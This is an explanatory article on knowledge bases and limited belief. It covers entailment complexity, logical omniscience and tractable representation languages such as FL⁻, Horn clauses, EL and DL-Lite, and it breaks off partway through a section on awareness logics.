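# Limited belief and tractable reasoning: what an agent with a knowledge base can conclude in polynomial time

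## Knowledge bases, entailment and why the answers are hard to compute

Knowledge representation is the part of logic and computer science that studies agents that store what they know as sentences and reason from them. An agent's knowledge base, or KB, is the finite set of logical sentences it takes to be true. *A First-Order Logic of Limited Belief Based on Possible Worlds* (Lakemeyer and Levesque, 2020) credits John McCarthy with introducing the idea of a knowledge-based system in 1963. Unlike a plain list of facts, a KB lets the agent answer questions whose answers nobody entered. A delivery robot that stores "every parcel on shelf two goes to Leeds" and "parcel 40 is on shelf two" should conclude that parcel 40 goes to Leeds. In general, though, working out such conclusions can take longer than any agent could wait. Theories of limited belief and tractable reasoning describe which conclusions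 an agent can reach in an acceptable time.

An agent consults its KB by posing a query, which is a sentence. When the KB is consistent, the answer is yes if the query follows from the KB, no if the query's negation follows, and unknown if neither does.

### A small KB

Suppose an agent wants to know whether a garage is empty. Three atoms, statements with no logical parts, are enough to describe the situation: p for "Ann took the car", q for "Bob took the car" and r for "the garage is empty". With ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the KB has three members:

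- p ∨ q: Ann or Bob took the car, perhaps together.
- ¬p ∨ r: if Ann took the car, the garage is empty.
- ¬q ∨ r: if Bob took the car, the garage is empty.

The sentence "if p then r" can be written as ¬p ∨ r, because both are false only when p is true and r is false. An atom or a negated atom is a literal, and a disjunction of literals, such as ¬p ∨ r, is a clause. A conjunction of clauses (joined by "and", written ∧) is in conjunctive normal form, or CNF. Every propositional sentence, meaning one built from atoms with "and", "or" and "not", has an equivalent in CNF, though sometimes a far longer one.

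The query is r. A KB entails a sentence if the sentence is true in every case where the whole KB is true. With three atoms, there are only eight cases to check.

| p | q | r | p ∨ q | ¬p ∨ r | ¬q ∨ r | Whole KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | T | T | T | T | **T** |
| T | T | F | T | F | F | F |
| T | F | T | T | T | T | **T** |
| T | F | F | T | F | T | F |
| F | T | T | T | T | T | **T** |
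| F | T | F | T | T | F | F |
| F | F | T | F | T | T | F |
| F | F | F | F | T | T | F |

The whole KB is true in three rows, and r is true in all of them, so the answer to r is yes. The query p is true in two of those rows and false in the third, so its answer is unknown, and the agent can be sure that somebody took the car but can't name the driver.

Entailment can also be tested by looking for a counterexample, a case that makes the KB true and the query false. A set of sentences is unsatisfiable when no case makes all of them true, so a KB entails a query exactly when the KB plus the query's negation is unsatisfiable. In the table, every row with r false also has a false clause, so there is no counterexample to r. This reformulation is useful because programmers have put great effort into SAT solvers, which test sets of clauses for satisfiability.

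### Deriving r without the table

Answering the garage question does not require writing out all eight rows. Three inference methods recur throughout the literature on limited reasoning, and all of them work directly on clauses.

Unit propagation uses a known literal to delete its complement from other clauses, and repeats until nothing changes. Suppose a neighbour reports seeing Ann drive off, so that the agent can add p:

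- The KB now contains p and ¬p ∨ r.
- Deleting ¬p from the clause leaves r.

Unit propagation takes little computation, since each useful step removes a literal and the KB has a limited number of them. But it misses some entailments. Without the neighbour's report, it derives nothing from the garage KB, where no clause consists of a single literal. If the agent adds ¬r, unit propagation does find a contradiction, because ¬r reduces the two "if" clauses to ¬p and ¬q, which together eliminate both literals of p ∨ q. Adding a literal in this way exposes the contradiction here, but unit propagation alone can't detect every contradiction. The four clauses p ∨ q, p ∨ ¬q, ¬p ∨ q and ¬p ∨ ¬q are jointly unsatisfiable, yet it derives nothing from them because none is a single literal.

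A case split supplies the missing starting point. The agent assumes each possible value of an atom in turn and keeps whatever follows in every case. Splitting on p gives:

- If p is true, ¬p ∨ r yields r.
- If p is false, p ∨ q yields q, and then ¬q ∨ r yields r.

Either way, the garage is empty. The agent could just as well split on the clause p ∨ q, supposing first that Ann took the car and then that Bob did.

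Resolution avoids assumptions altogether. From two clauses of which one contains an atom and the other its negation, it derives a new clause made of everything else in the pair. Two steps are enough for the garage:

- From p ∨ q and ¬p ∨ r, derive q ∨ r.
- From q ∨ r and ¬q ∨ r, derive r.

The drawback of resolution is that the clauses it derives accumulate. Each atom can appear in a clause unnegated, appear negated, or be absent, so n atoms allow 3ⁿ different clauses, even excluding those that contain both an atom and its negation.

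### What makes a problem hard

Eight rows are easy to check, but each additional atom doubles the number of rows, so n atoms need 2ⁿ. The last column below assumes a machine that checks a billion rows a second.

| Atoms (n) | n² | 2ⁿ | Time for the full table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 8 | negligible |
| 30 | 900 | about 10⁹ | about a second |
| 60 | 3,600 | about 10¹⁸ | about 37 years |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 10³⁰ | about 40 trillion years |

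At n = 300, the truth table has more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe, a comparison from Scientific American's *The Most Important Unsolved Problem in Computer Science*. Cleverer methods run into the same growth when they have to reason by cases. *The Tradeoff between Expressiveness and Tractability* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005) illustrates this with school algebra. If x − y = 1, and either x + 2y = 4 or 3x − y = 7, is y positive? It is, because y = 1 in the first case and y = 2 in the second. With thirty such either-or conditions, the same procedure would have to solve about a billion easy systems of equations.

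Complexity theorists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time may grow like n² or n³, where n is the size of the input, but not like 2ⁿ. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that are tractable in this sense. When only part of the input varies, n is the size of that part. An agent may store a million sentences and ask questions a dozen symbols long, so researchers often measure running time in the size of the KB alone, with the query and any set limit on reasoning effort held fixed. They call this measure data complexity.

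NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a machine can check in polynomial time. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, illustrate this with Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a finished one takes seconds. Satisfiability is in NP because a single truth-table row in which every clause is true proves that the clauses are satisfiable. For entailment, a "no" has a short proof. The row where Bob alone took the car, for example, shows that the garage KB does not entail p. A "yes" seems to require a guarantee about all the rows. Problems in which every "no" has a short, checkable proof form the class coNP.

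Propositional entailment is coNP-complete: it is in coNP and is at least as hard as every other problem in coNP. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in coNP and, by swapping yes and no answers, for every problem in NP. Lakemeyer and Levesque note that entailment is this hard even when the KB is a set of clauses without variables and the query is a single atom. It remains so when each clause has only three literals.

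PSPACE is the class of problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains both NP and coNP, because a machine can work through a truth table in little memory if it erases each row before starting the next. The hardest problems in PSPACE, called PSPACE-complete, resemble games. In one of them, two players take turns fixing the values of atoms, one trying to make a formula true and the other trying to make it false, and the problem is to decide who can force a win. Giving a player's first move doesn't prove that the player can force a win, because the player also needs an answer to every possible reply at every later turn.

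First-order logic adds "for all" and "there exists", so it can express statements about every parcel on a shelf. With this addition, entailment becomes undecidable, so no algorithm, however slow, answers every query correctly. Some procedures eventually confirm any entailment that holds, but they may run for ever on a query that does not follow. While such a procedure is running, the agent cannot tell whether it will ever finish.

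### Does the hardness rest on a proof?

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that first-order entailment is undecidable. The intractability of propositional entailment depends on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems with easily checked solutions have no polynomial-time algorithm. If P = NP, propositional entailment is tractable.

Whether P = NP was still an open question on 3 December 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reviewed it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but they disagree about how near a proof is. Fortnow does not expect one in his lifetime "by man or machine", whereas Aaronson (2026) wrote a week earlier, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, that he now felt one was not far off. Aaronson's optimism followed a run of AI-generated results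 that included a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture. That proof does not show that P ≠ NP, because it concerns circuits that only add and multiply, which could be much weaker than ordinary computation, as Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

One stronger assumption has fallen. The exponential-time hypothesis held that satisfiability for three-literal clauses requires time $2^{cn}$ for some constant c above zero, where n is the number of atoms. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed with a separate proof. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since found an elementary one, 18 pages long, according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the bound from OpenAI's paper: for clauses of any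 fixed length, the dominant factor in the running time is

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent now grows a little more slowly than n, so we can no longer safely assert that deciding entailment must take time exponential in the number of atoms. The bound is still far above any polynomial, and the improvement has no practical benefit. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, using the original paper's parameters, that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes anything that fits in a computer's memory.

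All these classifications concern the worst case. Fortnow points out that P ≠ NP could be true while SAT solvers work well on the problems people care about. An agent's designer can reasonably hope for that, but on present knowledge cannot promise that every query will be answered in polynomial time.

### Belief as truth in all possible worlds

The standard formal account of belief, which goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka in 1962, makes the difficulty worse. It models an agent's beliefs by the set of worlds the agent considers possible. A world is a complete way things might be, which in the garage example is a row of the truth table. The agent believes a sentence if and only if the sentence is true in all of those worlds. An agent whose only information is the garage KB considers possible the three worlds in which the whole KB is true. It has no belief about whether Ann took the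 car, because she took it in some of those worlds and not in others.

Suppose that an agent believes every sentence in some KB, and that the KB entails a further sentence φ. Because the agent believes the KB, every sentence in it is true in every world the agent considers possible. By the definition of entailment, φ is also true in all of those worlds, so the agent believes φ. This property, believing every logical consequence of what one believes, is called logical omniscience.

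The argument does not depend on the agent's intelligence or the time it has available. An agent that believes the axioms of a mathematical theory also believes all the theorems, including those with extremely long proofs. If an agent's beliefs contradict one another, no possible world satisfies them, so the agent trivially believes everything. The account also cannot represent drawing a conclusion. As Lakemeyer and Levesque observe, a KB containing p and "if p then q" picks out the same worlds as a KB that contains q as well, so the account cannot distinguish an agent that has yet to work out q from one that already has.

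Chen, Saffidine and Schwering (2018), in *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning*, object that the assumption usually requires far more than humans and robots are capable of, and that it makes reasoning harder to compute. The objection is right about agents, but the possible-worlds account still describes what an agent's information implies, and most of the later theories keep it for that purpose. Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, for instance, kept implicit belief, which covers whatever follows from the agent's information, and added explicit belief, which covers what the agent actively holds true.

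### Two places where the work piles up

Lakemeyer and Levesque trace the intractability of entailment to two sources. One is the effort of making full use of the information in the KB. In the garage example, no single clause settles r, so the agent has to combine all three. The difficulty comes from disjunction, or more broadly from incomplete knowledge. The clause p ∨ q means that at least one of p and q is true but leaves open which, so an agent has to cover both possibilities, and the combinations multiply as such clauses are added. Even when a KB settles every question, the answers may not be explicit in it. Brachman and Levesque give the example of p ∨ q, ¬p ∨ q and ¬p ∨ ¬q, which together entail that p is false and q is true, although neither ¬p nor q appears as a clause on its own.

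The other source of difficulty is the query. Some sentences are true by their form alone, such as "Ann and Bob both took the car, or Ann did not, or Bob did not", and recognising them takes work even when the KB is empty. A simple check for propositional queries is to convert the query to CNF and see whether every clause contains both an atom and its negation. The sentence about Ann and Bob becomes p ∨ ¬p ∨ ¬q and q ∨ ¬p ∨ ¬q, which both pass. The check is fast when the query is short, which is usually a fair assumption, but the conversion can make a long query exponentially longer.

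The check no longer works when sentences contain quantifiers. Lakemeyer and Levesque use the example ∃x∀y(P(y) ∨ ¬P(x)), which can be read as "there is someone such that, if that person took the car, everyone did". The sentence sounds false but is valid. If everyone took the car, x can be anyone. If somebody did not, x can be that person, which makes the "if" condition false. No general procedure decides which first-order sentences are valid. Simplifying the KB is therefore not enough, since an agent with an empty KB could still face an undecidable question.

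Researchers have responded in four main ways. Some restrict what the KB may contain so that fast algorithms exist, which Brachman and Levesque treat as a general trade-off between expressiveness and tractability. Others keep the language but redefine belief, so that an agent counts as believing only what it can derive with limited effort. A third approach is knowledge compilation, in which the agent translates its KB once, before any query arrives, into a form that allows quick answers, though the translation can be enormous. Finally, many working systems keep full logic and rely on good search methods, with no guarantee on time, so some queries are slow.

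## Restricting what the knowledge base can say

An agent can keep entailment as its standard of correctness if its designer limits the sentences it may store. Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman argued for this in a series of papers between 1984 and 1987, starting from how an agent uses its KB. Their 1985 paper, *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, compares two users of a theorem prover. A mathematician with an open problem can let the prover run for months and redirect it if it seems stuck. A robot that needs to know whether it is raining calls the prover as a subroutine and can't act until the call returns. It can't inspect or steer the subroutine, so the answer has to be correct and arrive on time.

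Levesque and Brachman considered two easier remedies. One was to build faster provers, but a faster prover is still not guaranteed to answer in time, and nobody could describe the "average" query well enough to promise good average performance. The other was to stop the prover after a fixed time and have it answer "unknown". That guarantees an answer, and a mistaken "unknown" does less harm than a mistaken "yes". But the agent's conclusions would then depend on the details of one program and its time limit, so a designer could no longer work them out from the KB alone.

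Restricting the language lets an agent compute exactly what its knowledge base entails in polynomial time. However, the agent then can't store some of what it knows, and Jon Doyle and Ramesh Patil later objected that this loss is too great. Levesque and Brachman themselves called the restriction a "pseudo-solution", since no method can provide full first-order reasoning with a time guarantee.

### What an agent leaves open

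Mathematicians use first-order logic largely to describe infinite collections, such as the numbers. An agent's domain is usually finite, and Levesque and Brachman observed that the agent needs the same logic mainly to record incomplete knowledge. For example, "Bill or George is a parent of Sue" doesn't specify which man is the parent, and "Bill has a male cousin" doesn't name the cousin. They wrote that expressive power determines "not so much what can be said, but what can be ...". Reasoning with such sentences may require a case split for each detail left open.

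An ordinary database, as its users read it, leaves almost nothing unknown. In one example, a database lists two computer science courses, csc248 and csc373, and a mathematics course. These entries alone don't determine how many computer science courses there are, because the two codes might name the same course and the list might be incomplete. But database users assume that different names stand for different things and that the list is complete (the closed-world assumption). Given both assumptions, the agent can count the computer science entries and conclude that there are two courses.

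Now suppose the agent knows that csc148 or csc149, or both, should also be on the list, and that csc373 is the only computer science course with an odd number. There are three courses, but the agent has to rule out csc149 before it can count them.

### FL and FL⁻

It is not always obvious which features of a language force an agent to reason by cases. The best-known demonstration concerns frame languages, which describe kinds of things by their attributes. Brachman and Levesque (1984), in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, distilled them into a small language called FL. Its concepts stand for sets of individuals and its roles for relations between individuals. Atoms name the basic concepts and roles, and four operators build new ones:

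- (AND c₁ … cₙ) is the concept of belonging to all of c₁ to cₙ.
- (ALL r c) is the concept of having only c's as r's. (ALL child doctor) covers anyone whose children are all doctors, including people with no children.
- (SOME r) is the concept of having at least one r.
- (RESTR r c) is a role that keeps only those r's that are c's. (RESTR child male) means "son".

FL⁻ is the same language without RESTR. In both languages, the agent's task is to decide subsumption. Concept a subsumes concept b if every b must be an a, whatever the atoms mean. For example, "person whose children are all doctors" subsumes "male person whose children are all rich doctors".

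For FL⁻, an agent can decide whether a subsumes b by matching parts:

1. Flatten nested ANDs in both concepts, and merge ALLs on the same role, so that (ALL child rich) and (ALL child doctor) become (ALL child (AND rich doctor)).
2. For each atom or SOME in a, look for the same item in b.
3. For each (ALL r x) in a, look for some (ALL r y) in b, and run the procedure again to check that x subsumes y.

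If every search succeeds, the answer is yes. The procedure runs in O(n²) time. It also finds every subsumption that holds. Brachman and Levesque proved this by constructing, for each way a search can fail, an interpretation in which some individual is a b but not an a.

With RESTR, matching part by part no longer works. Suppose that all of someone's male friends are tall and all of that person's doctor friends are rich. Then all the friends who are male doctors are tall and rich, although neither condition provides both properties. Worse, RESTR can force a case split even though FL has no operator for "or" or "not". Consider this concept:

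(AND (ALL (RESTR child (SOME pet)) happy) (ALL (RESTR child (ALL pet cat)) happy))

Suppose each of a person's children is happy if they have a pet, and also happy if all their pets are cats. Then all the children must be happy. The first condition covers those with a pet. The second covers the rest, because a child without pets has no pet that isn't a cat. To conclude that all the children are happy, the agent has to consider those with and without pets separately.

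Brachman and Levesque used RESTR to translate propositional entailment into subsumption. Their translation is easier to follow with descriptive names. Suppose an individual has scenarios and each scenario has facts. An atom p counts as true in a scenario if one of its facts is a p. Some facts are "impossible", and some scenarios are "discarded". The clause ¬p ∨ r from the garage KB, "if Ann took the car, the garage is empty", becomes a description of scenarios that violate it:

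(AND (ALL (RESTR fact r) impossible) (SOME (RESTR fact p)))

Such a scenario has a p-fact, and any r-fact in it is impossible. If the scenario contains no impossible facts, then p is true in it and r is false, which is exactly how the clause fails. The translation of the whole KB describes an individual for whom every scenario with an impossible fact is discarded, and so is every scenario that violates one of the clauses:

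(AND (ALL (RESTR scenario (SOME (RESTR fact impossible))) discarded) (ALL (RESTR scenario v₁) discarded) … (ALL (RESTR scenario vₖ) discarded))

Here each of v₁ to vₖ describes the violation of one clause. Any scenario that remains corresponds to a truth-table row in which the whole KB is true. The query gets the same translation. The query's concept subsumes the KB's concept exactly when every row that satisfies the KB also satisfies the query, that is, when the KB entails the query.

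The translation takes polynomial time, so a polynomial algorithm for subsumption in FL would also yield one for propositional entailment. Subsumption in FL is therefore coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in coNP. The 1984 paper calls it coNP-complete, but the translation proves only hardness, which is all the 1985 revision claims.

Brachman and Levesque called the effect of adding RESTR a "computational cliff". FL⁻ remains tractable with other additions that look just as risky, such as operators for "at least n" and for chains of roles, which together can express "a person with at least two grandchildren".

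### Clauses that are easy to reason with

A designer can also avoid the difficulty by using only Horn clauses. A Horn clause has at most one unnegated atom, so it can serve as a rule with a single conclusion, such as "if p and q, then r". For propositional Horn KBs, unit propagation finds every contradiction. If it stops without finding one, each clause still to be satisfied has at least two literals, at most one of them unnegated, so making all the remaining atoms false satisfies every clause. To test whether the KB entails an atom, the agent adds the atom's negation, which is itself a Horn clause, and propagates in linear time. The guarantee does not extend to the programming language Prolog, whose Horn rules may contain function symbols such as "the father of". Levesque and Brachman point out that entailment is then undecidable.

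The garage KB is not Horn, because p ∨ q has two unnegated atoms, but it is still tractable because none of its clauses has more than two literals. Resolving two such clauses never produces a clause with more than two literals, and n atoms allow only about 2n² clauses of one or two literals. The agent can therefore derive every clause that resolution produces from the KB in polynomial time. Resolving two three-literal clauses can give a clause with four literals, which can lead to still longer ones.

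One can also read a two-literal clause as a pair of implications. The clause p ∨ q means "if not p, then q" and "if not q, then p". Starting from ¬r, the garage KB gives a chain:

¬r → ¬p → q → r

Assuming that the garage is not empty implies that it is empty, so the KB entails r. To establish this, the agent only needs to follow arrows in a graph.

Thomas Schaefer proved in 1978 that there are few islands of this kind. Suppose a designer fixes a finite list of constraint types, and a KB may contain any conjunction of constraints of those types. Satisfiability is polynomial if all the types belong to one of six families, and NP-complete otherwise. Four of the families are useful for answering queries:

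- conjunctions of Horn clauses
- conjunctions of clauses with at most one negated atom
- conjunctions of clauses with at most two literals
- parity conditions, such as "an odd number of p, q and r are true", which Gaussian elimination solves

In one of the other two families, every constraint holds when all atoms are true, and in the other, every constraint holds when all atoms are false. Testing satisfiability is therefore trivial, but this doesn't help with entailment, because adding the negation of a query can rule out the all-true or all-false assignment.

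Schaefer's result is called a dichotomy because every problem it classifies is either solvable in polynomial time or NP-complete. If P ≠ NP, other problems in NP are neither. The result considers only the form of individual constraints, so a KB outside the six families may still be easy if its constraints share few atoms, or if Horn clauses approximate it well enough.

### Vivid and proper KBs

A stricter way to avoid reasoning by cases is to leave disjunction out of the KB. Levesque called a KB vivid if it is a complete and consistent set of literals. Unlike a KB that is merely complete, a vivid KB explicitly contains each atom or its negation, so the agent can evaluate a query piece by piece. A disjunction follows if one of its parts does, and a negation follows if the sentence it negates does not.

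Levesque and Brachman compare a vivid KB to a map. A cartographer can't draw a river that passes through one of two distant towns without choosing which, and the designer of a vivid KB may have to make the same kind of choice. In their 2005 lecture slides, Brachman and Levesque give the example of Serge, who works in either Toronto or Montreal. An agent could assume one city by default, but would sometimes be wrong. If a picnic will take place on 2, 3 or 4 June, the agent can store the interval instead of picking a date, and so avoid the risk of error.

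Levesque's proper KBs, which he introduced in 1998, allow incomplete knowledge, but only about which literals are true. Each sentence attaches a condition, stated purely in terms of equality, to a literal. With ⊃ for "if … then", an example is:

$$\forall x\,(x \neq \mathit{parcel40} \supset \neg \mathit{Fragile}(x))$$

According to the sentence, no parcel other than parcel 40 is fragile, and parcel 40 may or may not be. The agent can't store "parcel 40 or parcel 41 is fragile", and it can't store that some parcel is fragile without naming the parcel.

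Levesque's procedure for answering queries gives a literal the value 1 if the KB entails it, 0 if the KB entails its negation, and ½ otherwise. It evaluates "and" as the minimum of the values, "or" as the maximum, and "not" as one minus the value. For a quantifier, it checks the names in the KB and the query, plus one name that appears in neither. For a fixed query, this takes polynomial time.

The values 1 and 0 are always correct, but a query may get ½ even when the KB entails it or its negation. If the KB contains only p, the query (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ ¬q) gets ½, although it follows from p. Levesque proved that this never happens for queries in a certain normal form. Some such limit on queries is unavoidable, because first-order validity is undecidable. His later proper⁺ KBs also allow disjunctions, which bring back case splits.

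### EL and large medical vocabularies

Researchers developed frame languages into description logics, which divide a KB into a TBox of general statements and an ABox of facts about individuals. In their notation, C ⊑ D means every C is a D, and ⊓ means "and". FL's (ALL r c) becomes ∀r.C, while ∃r.C describes anything with at least one r that is a C.

Until the early 2000s, researchers looking for tractable description logics focused on extensions of FL₀, which has only ⊓ and ∀r.C. *Pushing the EL Envelope* (Baader, Brandt and Lutz, 2005) compared FL₀ with EL, which has ⊓, ∃r.C and a concept that covers everything. Their complexity differs once the agent has a TBox. A TBox is acyclic if no definition leads back to itself, and general if it may contain any statement of the form C ⊑ D.

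| TBox | Subsumption in FL₀ | Subsumption in EL |
|---|---|---|
| None | polynomial | polynomial |
| Acyclic definitions | coNP-complete | polynomial |
| Cyclic definitions | PSPACE-complete | polynomial |
| General | ExpTime-complete | polynomial |

ExpTime is the class of problems solvable in time 2 to the power of some polynomial. Its hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so FL₀ with a general TBox is intractable even if P = NP. *Subsumption in FL⊥reg with TBoxes Is in ExpTime* (Henne, Morawska and Parys, 2026) extends the comparison to languages that can describe role chains of any length, such as all the prerequisites of a course's prerequisites. In these languages, subsumption is PSPACE-complete even without a TBox.

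Brandt (2004), in *Polynomial Time Reasoning in a Description Logic with Existential Restrictions, GCI Axioms*, proved the polynomial bound for general EL TBoxes and illustrated it with a small medical one. It includes these statements, simplified slightly here:

- Pericarditis ⊑ Inflammation ⊓ ∃location.Pericardium
- Inflammation ⊑ Disease
- Pericardium ⊑ ∃containedIn.Heart
- Disease ⊓ ∃location.∃componentOf.Heart ⊑ HeartDisease

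A further statement specifies that if one thing is contained in another, it is also a component of it. The algorithm keeps a set of known superclasses for each concept name. For Pericarditis, it adds Inflammation and then Disease. It also adds HeartDisease, because Pericarditis is located in the pericardium, which is a component of the heart.

With N names, the algorithm adds at most N² such entries and never has to consider alternatives. If a superclass never enters the set, we can build a counterexample from the entries. *Moose* (2026) includes a version of this result, verified by the proof checker Lean, for an extension of EL. The choice of algorithm also matters, since Brandt found EL TBoxes on which a standard method for richer description logics takes exponentially many steps.

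Baader and colleagues showed that EL stays polynomial with statements that two classes are disjoint, names for individuals and transitive roles. Adding any one of negation, disjunction, ∀r.C or "at least two r's" makes subsumption ExpTime-complete. The last of these introduces a disjunction implicitly. For example, if every operation has a surgeon and an anaesthetist among its staff, then either one person fills both positions or the operation has at least two staff members. A TBox with "at least two" can attach a different consequence to each possibility, so the agent must reason by cases.

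Baader and colleagues gave a general form of this test for data types such as numbers and strings. They call a data type convex if any set of conditions that implies a disjunction also implies one of its parts. Numbers with both "greater than 0" and "at most 0" are not convex, because every number meets one condition or the other. Adding any non-convex data type to EL makes subsumption ExpTime-hard.

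The 2005 paper showed that inverse roles make subsumption PSPACE-hard but left their exact complexity open. In a follow-up, *Pushing the EL Envelope Further*, Baader, Brandt and Lutz found that symmetric roles make subsumption ExpTime-hard. Haase and Lutz (2008) could then report that, with general TBoxes, every extension in the two papers was either tractable or ExpTime-complete.

EL is also expressive enough for some very large vocabularies. The medical terminology SNOMED uses it, and the Gene Ontology needs only EL plus one transitive role. EL is the basis of OWL 2 EL, one of three restricted versions, or profiles, of the World Wide Web Consortium's ontology language OWL 2. *Consequence-based Reasoning for Lightweight Description Logics* (Klinov and Parsia, 2013) reports that in 2009 Yevgeny Kazakov's program worked out the whole class hierarchy of Galen, another medical KB, in a few seconds.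 These successes are good evidence that Levesque and Brachman's approach works when knowledge consists mainly of definitions and classifications. The evidence is weaker for diagnosis, because a doctor can't record "appendicitis or an ovarian cyst" in EL.

### DL-Lite and large databases

The DL-Lite family is for agents with modest TBoxes and a great many facts. *The DL-Lite Family and Relations* (Artale, Calvanese and colleagues, 2014) describes the restrictions that the family's original members share. A concept can express that something has an r, or is an r of something, but not what kind of thing is at the other end. No statement can express a disjunction.

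These limits let the agent put everything relevant from the TBox into the query. Suppose the TBox contains Professor ⊑ ∃teaches, and a user asks who teaches something. The agent rewrites the question as "who has a teaching record or is listed as a professor?" and passes it to an ordinary database. Because the rewriting doesn't depend on the data, the data complexity of answering such queries is in AC⁰, a class far below P that includes ordinary database queries. DL-Lite is the basis of the OWL 2 QL profile.

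Combining two features can make reasoning intractable even when each is harmless on its own. A role inclusion might state that everyone who supervises a person also knows that person. A functionality constraint might state that each person has at most one supervisor. Artale and colleagues found that the simplest DL-Lite logic stays tractable with either feature. With both, checking that a KB is consistent becomes ExpTime-complete, and checking whether an individual belongs to a concept becomes P-complete in data complexity, which means it is as hard as any problem in P.

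EL's data complexity is also P-complete, which rules out rewriting its queries for an ordinary database. For about two decades, this left DL-Lite as the only practical choice for query rewriting. Arpasi, Bednarczyk and Ortiz (2026), in *A Horn extension of DL-Lite with NL data complexity*, found a logic between the two that extends DL-Lite with rules that follow a chain of links, such as "anything connected to an infected machine is infected". It excludes rules that need two chains at once, such as "anything with both an infected supplier and an infected customer is infected". An agent can rewrite queries over this logic into part of GQL, a query language for graph databases. The data complexity is NL, the class of problems that need very little memory, such as finding a path through a graph. But when the TBox also varies, reasoning is PSPACE-complete.

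Even in a restricted language, tractability depends on what the agent is asked to do. Real data often contradict the TBox, and one remedy is to assign a penalty for violating each statement and consider only interpretations whose total penalty is within a set limit. *Data Complexity of Querying Description Logic Knowledge Bases under Cost-Based Semantics* (2025) proves that this makes querying NP-hard for EL with disjointness, for any limit of at least 1. By contrast, according to *Tractable Reasoning and Conjunctive Query Answering for Defeasible DL-Lite under Rational Closure* (2026), DL-Lite can include rules with exceptions, such as "birds normally fly", with essentially no increase in complexity.

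### What "more expressive" means

Brachman and Levesque's trade-off relates complexity to expressive power, but for several years researchers compared the expressive power of languages only informally. *A Formal Definition for the Expressive Power of Knowledge Representation Languages* (Baader 1990) defined it in terms of models, the interpretations that make a KB true. A KB in one language expresses a KB in another if the two have the same models, ignoring auxiliary symbols and differences in naming. One language can express another if it has such a KB for every KB of the other. To prove that a language can't express something, one finds models that no KB in the language can match. Baader used this method to prove that FL is more expressive than FL⁻, which Levesque and Brachman had argued only informally.

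The definition also shows that a more expressive language doesn't always have higher complexity. FL⁻ is more expressive than FL₀, because it can state that something has an r, yet subsumption takes quadratic time in both. Languages with the same expressive power can also differ in complexity. Adding acyclic definitions to FL₀ doesn't change what a KB can express, because a designer can replace each defined name with its definition until only basic names remain. But subsumption is coNP-complete before the replacement and quadratic afterwards.

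The explanation lies in the size of the input. Take a series of definitions in which each concept mentions the previous one twice:

$$A_{i+1} \equiv \forall r.A_i \sqcap \forall s.A_i$$

After n definitions, the fully expanded version of the last concept contains 2ⁿ copies of A₀. The algorithm's running time is quadratic in the size of that expansion, so it can be exponential in the size of the original KB. Baader concluded that designers should compare how compactly languages express things as well as what they can express. Given two equally expressive languages, he preferred the more compact one, even if its worst-case complexity is higher.

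## Separating what is explicitly believed from what follows

Restricting the language works well when an agent's knowledge fits the restriction. An agent that needs to store "appendicitis or an ovarian cyst" can instead keep the full language and store any sentence in its KB, without being committed to believing everything the sentence entails.

Levesque distinguished what an agent explicitly believes from what follows from those beliefs, which it believes only implicitly. Implicit belief is belief as the possible-worlds account defines it, so it is as hard to compute as entailment. Explicit belief might be easier to compute, depending on which beliefs count as explicit. In the 1980s, some researchers treated beliefs as sentences, so that an agent believes the sentences it has stored or derived. Levesque instead defined explicit belief in terms of truth, but required a sentence to be true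 in a wider range of cases than the possible-worlds account does.

### Beliefs as stored and derived sentences

Many AI programs of the period combined a database of sentences with an inference procedure that missed some of their consequences. Konolige (1984), in *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, based a theory of belief on this design. An agent in the deduction model has a base set of sentences and a set of inference rules, which may be incomplete. It applies the rules until they produce nothing new, and it believes exactly the sentences in the resulting set.

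Suppose the garage agent's only rule is unit propagation. It believes the three clauses it started with (p ∨ q, ¬p ∨ r and ¬q ∨ r), but it does not believe r, "the garage is empty". If a neighbour reports that Ann drove off, the agent adds p to its base set and comes to believe r. An agent with resolution as its rule believes r without the report. Before the report, the two agents store the same sentences and have the same implicit beliefs, so the difference between them is due entirely to their rules.

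The rules also determine how long the reasoning takes. Unit propagation is fast, while resolution can take exponential time. Konolige's agents always apply their rules until nothing new follows, so the model describes which conclusions they reach but not how long they take to reach them.

Algorithmic knowledge, which Halpern and Pucella discuss in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, is more flexible. The agent has an algorithm that answers each query with "Yes", "No" or "?". A sound algorithm answers "Yes" only if the query is true in every world the agent considers possible, and "No" only if it is false in at least one. It can answer "?" to any query, so it can give up after a second and still be sound. But this approach has the same drawback that Levesque and Brachman saw in time limits, since a designer has to know the details of the program to predict what the agent will believe.

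### Awareness

*Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern, 1985) presents three logics for agents that are not logically omniscient. One extends Levesque's logic to several agents. Another treats an agent as a society of minds, each with its own cluster of beliefs. Each cluster contains all its own consequences, but the agent need not combine clusters. If one cluster contains p ∨ q and another contains "if p then r" and "if q then r", the agent may not believe r.

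The remaining logic adds awareness, on the grounds that an agent can't have beliefs about a concept it has never thought of. It gives each agent a set A of sentences of which the agent is aware, and defines explicit belief as follows:

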